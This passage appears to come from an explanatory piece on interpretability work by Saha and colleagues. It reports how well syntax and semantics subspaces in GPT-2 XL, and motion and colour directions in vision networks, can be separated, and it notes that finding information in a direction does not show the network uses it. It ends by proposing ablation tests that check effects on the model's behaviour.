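$$\frac{\text{retrieval in the syntax subspace} - \text{retrieval in the semantics subspace}}{\text{retrieval in the syntax subspace}}$$

where both terms measure how often the search found a sentence with matching structure. The score for semantics used paraphrases and exchanged the two subspaces. In GPT-2 XL, counting only the single nearest neighbour, both scores were 0.00 when the subspaces consisted of whole neurons. With directions at any angle, they were 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for semantics.

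These results show that an experimenter can separate the two kinds of information, but not that the model uses them separately. Saha and colleagues' language model experiments don't remove a subspace and measure the effect on the model's predictions, although they write in their abstract that syntax and semantics "dissociate under subspace ablation".

In the motion and colour networks, an older method found one direction that predicted motion and another that predicted colour, each explaining about three quarters of the variation. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points, so information can be easy to find in a direction that the network hardly needs.

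Saha and colleagues suggest behavioural tests as the next step for their vision and language experiments. In a language model, an experimenter could remove the syntax subspace while the model runs and check whether it makes more grammatical errors but still distinguishes between meanings. The experimenter could then remove the semantics subspace instead and check for the opposite pattern.
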